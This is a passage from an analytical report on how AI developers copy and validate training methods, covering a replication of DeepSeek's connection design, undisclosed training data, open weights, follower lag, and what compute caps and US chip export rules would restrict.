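| DeepSeek's design | 1.659 | 55.0 | 1.561 | 62.9 |
| Learned reading and writing, no mixing | 1.660 | 55.4 | 1.561 | 62.8 |
| Learned reading and writing, unrestricted mixing | 1.657 | 56.2 | not tested | not tested |

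An outside team using the published method confirmed DeepSeek's main claim. The design lowered the loss by 0.019 in the team's smaller model and 0.018 in its larger one, close to the 0.021 that DeepSeek had measured with 27 billion parameters. The groups used different data, so the numbers need not match exactly.

The reason for the benefit is less certain. Removing the mixing made almost no difference, so DeepSeek's restriction seems to make mixing safe by removing most of what it contributes. A developer could get the same result with a simpler design. Tencent used connections without mixing in a preview of its Hy4 model. Zhang and colleagues propose SimpleHC, which drops the mixing and also calculates the reading and writing amounts for four steps at a time. It reached the same loss of 1.561 in the larger model.

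Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek's design slowed training by 26.8 percent in their narrowest model but by only about 7 percent in their widest, which is as wide as some leading models. The 7 percent figure is close to DeepSeek's own. By Kaplan's exponent, reducing loss from 1.579 to 1.561 is equivalent to using about 1.25x as much compute. A 7 percent slowdown would leave most of that gain, while a 26.8 percent slowdown would cancel it. The conversion is rough, and the team did not measure the loss in its narrowest model, but the results suggest another way a method can produce a net gain only at large scale.

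Zhang and colleagues also stress-tested 230-billion-parameter models by raising the learning rate to ten times its normal value. DeepSeek's design became unstable, with huge spikes in the corrections to the parameters, while the two designs without mixing stayed stable. The very large values first appeared in the expert layers. The program that restricts the mixing then failed to enforce the restriction in at least one case, and the mixing made those values even larger.

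DeepSeek trained V4 at a normal learning rate and capped values inside the experts, so this result doesn't show that V4 was at risk. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may help explain why the cap was useful. DeepSeek described the connections in one paper and the cap in a later one, so a developer that copied only the first paper might have missed a safeguard. Zhang's team was also promoting its own alternative, and small differences between the average scores may be due to chance.

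The study shows how much testing a published method can still need. Zhang and colleagues trained 17 versions of the smaller model and four of the larger one. They don't report how many tokens they used, so the compute is unknown. A developer willing to copy DeepSeek's design unchanged could have skipped all 21 runs, but its model would have been slower to train.

### What the papers leave out

The inventors of the methods above described them in unusual detail, but developers disclose much less about training data. DeepSeek reports that V4's training text included web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and a larger collection in languages other than English and Chinese, and that it filtered out automatically generated and templated web pages. It doesn't give the proportions, the filters' exact rules or the results of the experiments behind them, so another developer couldn't rebuild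 the dataset from the description.

Patel and Han argue in the title of a September 2026 post that "pretraining progress is mostly coming from data". If that is right, a copier that reproduces a leader's architecture and optimizer but not its data will miss most of the improvement.

DeepSeek's results are consistent with data playing a large role but can't establish that it did. Before fine-tuning, V4-Flash beat the older V3.2 on most benchmarks with about a third as many active parameters. DeepSeek credits better architecture, data and training, without separating their effects. It also trained V4-Flash on more than twice as much text as V3, and the extra text made up for some of the model's smaller size. The improvement in V4.1-Flash has the same problem. An ablation that trained the new architecture on the old data, and the old architecture on the new data, would show much more clearly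 how much the data contributed, but DeepSeek hasn't published one.

Data work can be expensive, as it was for Ai2's Olmo 3. Ai2 releases its data, so a copier can avoid much of that cost. When a company keeps its data secret, a copier has to build and test its own.

Even full disclosure wouldn't always be enough. Mohri and colleagues found that the best filter depends on the size of the model, so a follower with much less compute than the leader might need a stricter filter than the leader used, even if both had access to the same web pages.

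Papers also tend to leave out settings that failed. DeepSeek reports that it capped values in V4's experts at 10, but not how the model behaved with caps of 5 or 50. A copier can use 10 and hope it works. If it changes the optimizer or the model's width, it may have to repeat the tests, because it doesn't know how close DeepSeek's choice was to failing.

Copying a design without its specialized code can also use extra chip time. In the widest models that Zhang and colleagues timed, SimpleHC slowed training by 22.5 percent when they wrote it in PyTorch, a standard programming tool, but by only 2.4 percent after they wrote specialized code for the same design. A developer that copied the equations but not the code would have needed about 20 percent more chip time for the same run. The team has released its code, and DeepSeek has also published some of its specialized programs, which saves copiers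 more than a paper alone could.

Interactions between components may be the hardest thing to copy. Moonshot needed QK-Clip because it combined Muon with latent attention, and DeepSeek avoided needing it by changing the attention layers. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reports another possible conflict, between Muon and the router that distributes tokens among experts. Even if a good paper supports each component, a developer that takes one from DeepSeek, another from Moonshot and a third from Z.ai may be the first to combine all three, and would then have to validate the combination itself. Copying one developer's complete recipe is safer, but the follower then can't use improvements from elsewhere without testing them first.

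### What open weights add

Open weights fill some of these gaps. Anyone who downloads V4-Pro can check the size and shape of every layer, measure the values inside the network and test the model on new tasks. They can also fine-tune it or use it to generate training text. The model and its accompanying code may clarify details of the architecture that the paper leaves unclear.

The weights don't include the dataset, the failed runs or most of the training settings. They also fit only one architecture. V4-Pro has 61 layers and is 7,168 units wide, so a deeper or wider model needs parameters that aren't in the download. A developer can start a larger model from pieces of a smaller one, but it still has to train the new parameters and test whether the combination works.

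DeepSeek had V4-Pro's weights, data, software and experimental records when it developed V4.1-Flash, but still had to pay for a full pre-training run. An outsider with only the weights would have to spend at least as much to train a similar model with the same methods, plus whatever it took to reconstruct the rest of the recipe.

A company that only wants to offer a good model may need nothing more than the downloaded one. But a scale-dependent method is valuable mainly for what it lets a developer do in its next, larger run. Open weights prove that the method worked at one size, but the developer still needs compute to find out whether the advantage will continue at ten times that size.

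### How far behind the followers are

Followers don't seem to trail the leaders by a long time, as they should if copying were slow or expensive. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek places V4-Pro roughly three to six months behind the leading models in reasoning. In April, Epoch AI described the lag of open models as fairly constant over time, although it quoted Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, warning that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

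A short lag is weak evidence that copying is responsible, partly because it leaves little time to copy, especially if the leader has published nothing. Epoch AI allows about three months for a training run, so a follower four months behind has only one month to learn how the leader's new model works, test the methods and prepare its own run. Followers are more likely to be using methods from earlier models, or to have developed similar ones at the same time.

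Compute growth can also produce a short lag. Suppose the leaders' training compute grows fivefold each year, and better methods, available to everyone, make each unit of compute three times as effective each year. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, so a four-month lag is a gap of only about 2.5x. A follower with 40 percent of a leader's training compute would be about four months behind without being especially good at copying. A follower with a tenth of the compute would be about ten months behind, and would need a further fourfold gain in efficiency to cut the lag to four months.

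Nobody has all the numbers needed to tell which case is closer to the truth. Epoch AI's tenfold gap mostly refers to companies' total compute budgets, and the gap in training compute may be different. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers has stayed about the same, and that this is why the capability gap has too. If so, the followers' steady lag depends at least as much on their access to chips as on their access to papers.

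The measured lag also depends on what the benchmarks test. A model can do well on a popular set of programming problems and badly on unfamiliar work, so a developer that concentrates on well-known tests will appear closer to the leaders than it is. The comparison uses released models, so if leaders keep their best models to themselves for longer, the measured lag will shrink even if followers have learned nothing new.

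In a 2026 study, the research group MIT FutureTech examined whether leading developers have a "secret sauce". It analyzed 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025, separating the effects of training compute, release date and developer. Among the most capable models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance. Developers' own methods mattered more among smaller models, and two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they used compute.

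That result suggests that secret methods are not the main reason why the leaders are ahead. But companies could have few important secrets either because they quickly copy one another or because they work on the same problems with similar staff and find similar answers independently. In either case, a comparison of developers would show little difference between their methods, and it wouldn't show what any of them spent on finding or checking those methods. The study is also a poor guide to scale-dependent gains. If a method works best in very large runs, the developers with the most compute benefit most from it, and a statistical model can easily attribute part of the method's effect to compute.

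Followers can also narrow the gap through distillation, which means training on text written by a leader's model. In 2026 Anthropic, a competitor, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, and says roughly 4 billion are enough to distill DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, into a smaller model. Distilled models can perform worse than the original, even when the original is openly available. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Distillation also doesn't show a follower how the original was trained. If the leader found a method that cuts compute twelvefold in its largest runs, a follower could collect billions of tokens from the resulting model without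 learning the method.

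## What the dispute implies for export controls and compute caps

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and some researchers want an international cap on the compute anyone may use for training. Whether such limits would slow the discovery of better training methods depends on how much compute that discovery requires. Barnett and Josephson reached opposite conclusions on this question in 2025.

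### Whether export controls slow discovery

Barnett infers that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states probably already have enough chips for experiments like the ones on his list. He also concludes that only very tight compute caps would slow progress dramatically, since about half the methods needed no more than GPT-2's training compute or eight H100s. A cap on hardware is even looser if researchers can run experiments for a long time. Eight H100s running for a year at 40 percent of peak speed perform about 10^23 FLOP, nearly as much as the Chinchilla experiments took.

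Barnett thinks it is probably worth giving up some speed for safety, and he isn't arguing for weaker controls. He wants governments to combine caps with other measures, such as legal frameworks. He also expects caps to matter more over time. If his trends continue, the median method of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, so caps at those levels might slow progress, but they would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train leading models in 2025.

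Josephson expects hardware controls to slow progress by making it harder to discover and validate major compute-dependent methods, like those in DeepSeek-V3. He doesn't expect the controls to stop progress, because developers can still find compute-independent improvements.

The disagreement is mostly about validation. Barnett's totals leave out most large-scale checks, but Josephson's conclusion depends on those checks. A chip shortage could therefore barely slow the search for new methods and still delay when developers trust one in a large run. But Josephson's conclusion also requires that developers under export controls make the discoveries themselves. If they can read about a method that already works in large runs, the controls mainly limit what they can do with it.

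DeepSeek's record doesn't settle the matter, because V3 shows what a developer could do under fairly loose controls. The company validated V3's methods on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the original limits. Washington tightened the rules a year later to stop sales of chips that fell just below the thresholds, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. Newer Chinese models may be an even worse guide. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China.

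Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay on DeepSeek defends export controls on different grounds. In a passage that Josephson quotes, Amodei argues that when training becomes more efficient, companies usually spend more on it, because smarter models are so valuable that companies put all the savings into training them. On this view, an efficient Chinese model is no reason to abandon export controls, since each chip is worth more to whoever has it. The argument doesn't depend on discovery being expensive, and it would hold even if everyone could copy every method for free.

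How a scale-dependent method affects the controls depends on what they are for. If the aim is to stay ahead, the method makes the controls work better, because it widens the gap even when both sides adopt it. But in the invented example, a follower limited to 10^24 FLOP can use the method to match an old-method run of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so controls meant to keep that follower from a capability that used to take 10^25 FLOP have failed.

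### What different limits restrict

A government could limit how many chips a developer has, the size of a single training run, or what developers publish and release. These limits affect different parts of the work. The word "compute" can refer to either of the first two, and policy arguments often switch between them.

| Limit | Search | Validation | Execution | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less total hardware | Fewer tests | Fewer large tests | Smaller or fewer final runs | Same access to methods, less compute for using them |
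| A cap on single runs | Little effect, if small runs are informative | No tests above the cap | No final runs above the cap | Same access to methods, but no use of them above the cap |
| Fewer papers and open weights | More for followers to repeat | More for followers to repeat | No effect on those who train their own models | A direct restriction |

A developer with plenty of chips and a cap of 10^23 FLOP per run could test a thousand methods at 10^22 FLOP each. But it could not run the final test of a scale-dependent method, which is to check whether the predicted gain appears in a much larger run. A developer with few chips and no cap is allowed to run that test, but it only has enough compute to do so for one or two methods, and it has to give up many smaller experiments.

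A cap on single runs also leaves predictions about larger runs untested. In the earlier example, a scaling ladder that ended at 10^23 FLOP predicted a gain of 10x to 16x at 10^25 FLOP. Nobody could check this without breaking the cap, but a developer that broke it would already know which methods to try first.

Barnett conflates two of these limits. He defines a FLOP cap as a limit on all operations a developer performs over some period, such as 10^21 FLOP a month, but his chart's caption describes a limit on training runs. His data are totals for whole papers. A paper with a hundred runs of 10^20 FLOP would exceed a total cap of 10^21 FLOP, even though each run would comply with a single-run cap of the same size. A cap on single runs would therefore block fewer of the methods on his list than his chart suggests.

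### How well a cap on training runs would hold

Better methods weaken any fixed cap, because a run of the permitted size produces a more capable model each year. Forethought considers a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. According to the proposal, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the cap would match today's 10^26 FLOP runs in a little over four years. The agreement would therefore also ban research into better algorithms, though the proposal describes such a ban as normally a bad idea.

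Forethought argues that the cap would hold better than this, which makes the research ban less necessary. If much of the yearly gain came from known methods that saved more compute as runs grew, that part of the gain would end when runs stopped growing. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. At the slower rate, it would be about seven years before a run at the cap could match today's largest. Nearly all of that slower progress came from the switch to the Transformer, so the wait would be much longer without another discovery of that kind.

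But 10^18 FLOP is a poor stand-in for a cap a million times higher. A new scale-dependent method would save far more at 10^24 FLOP, and developers would get the whole gain as soon as they adopted it. In the invented example, the method halves the value of a developer's compute at 10^18 FLOP and multiplies it by 13 at 10^24. A cap might therefore work well for years and then lose much of its effect after one discovery. It would also do little to prevent that discovery, because the largest of DeepSeek's twelve ablations for V3 used about a tenth of the compute that the proposed agreement would allow in one run.

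Josephson is less confident about thresholds. He says compute-independent improvements make them harder to define, because significant gains may occur below the expected amount of compute. But he also estimates that such improvements account for only about 1 percent of past gains, and if so, they should weaken a threshold only slowly. A better reason for his doubt is that a limit on training compute doesn't cover methods that use extra compute when a model answers a question.

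Forethought also considers the reverse policy, letting training runs grow while governments hold back algorithmic research. A proposal called *AI 2040* would slow algorithmic progress and let the largest runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. Forethought thinks this would work worse than people have assumed, because scale-dependent methods become more obvious as runs grow. If the formula in the invented example held that far, a botched version that captured only a twentieth of the gain would give about 2x in a run of 10^26 FLOP and more than 60x in a run of 10^32. Researchers could easily overlook 2x but could hardly miss 60x. Larger runs would also let them find new methods that don't show up in smaller runs.

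Forethought calls the historical record "moderate evidence" for this conclusion. The conclusion depends on future methods resembling past ones, and most of the past gain came from a single architecture. If the remaining improvements are mostly scale-invariant, larger runs won't make them easier to find, and suppressing research could work better than Forethought expects.

### What American chip rules limit now

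American export rules mainly limit total hardware. Since January 2026, the Commerce Department has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Reuters reports that the government approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Many haven't arrived. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping these chips to Chinese customers.

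Several large Chinese internet companies had nevertheless obtained about 10,000 H200s each. At 40 percent of peak speed, these chips perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year. That is enough for roughly 2,500 experiments of the size Josephson calls mid-scale, or more than 80 times all the published experiments on Barnett's list. But a single run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Mohri and colleagues' estimate for the largest current pre-training runs, would take about four years. These companies also need chips to serve their users, and smaller developers have far fewer chips. Still, the figures support Barnett on search, at least for the richest Chinese companies. They lack the compute for the largest final runs and for tests close to that size.

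A rule that took effect on November 19 restricts rented computing power as well. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will give a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centers that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a license.

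The rule could remove a lot of compute. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access supplies about 24 percent of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips about 22 percent. If a developer that uses a tenth of its R&D compute for final runs and the rest for discovery lost 24 percent of the total, it would have to cut discovery by 27 percent to keep its final runs unchanged. Losing the smuggled share too would raise that cut to about half. The 24 and 22 percent figures are national averages, so some developers would lose much more than others. Domestic chips are unlikely to fill the gap soon, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

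However, the threshold leaves room for search. In a year, 750 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, almost as much as V4-Pro's final run took. The limit also applies separately to each data center or group of linked data centers. Because search consists of many separate small runs, a company could spread them over several unconnected data centers, unless the Commerce Department treated that as evasion. A very large run needs thousands of chips working together. The rule may therefore act partly as a cap on large runs, restricting execution and late validation more than search.

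### Publications and open weights

The United States has dropped a control that might have limited copying. A 2025 rule covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting with those trained using at least 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The government never enforced it, and the November rule removed it. The 2025 rule would not have stopped anyone from publishing a training method or releasing open weights.

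American officials have paid more attention to distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a White House memorandum from April that found foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling models on an industrial scale. Preventing distillation would deny followers useful training text but little knowledge of methods.

For now, companies decide for themselves how much others can copy, and they often change their minds. In April 2026 Epoch AI described Alibaba as moving toward closed releases. Meta, which had argued for open models in 2024, reportedly planned to keep its next model closed at first and release open versions later. Baidu had earlier abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1.

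Secrecy at American companies would once have held back Chinese developers more than it does today. Of the 17 methods that Barnett identified in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed only five, and he suspects even this overstates its share because companies tend to cite their own work. More recently, Moonshot and DeepSeek have published much of what is publicly known about using Muon in very large models. American restrictions on publishing would not stop those two companies from learning from each other.

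If Chinese developers stopped publishing, the chip controls would slow them more. Without DeepSeek's published account of V3, Moonshot might have wanted a much larger test model than Moonlight, one as large relative to K2 as V2 was to V3. Training it would have taken about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the compute beyond what Moonlight took would have been more than a quarter of K2's final run.
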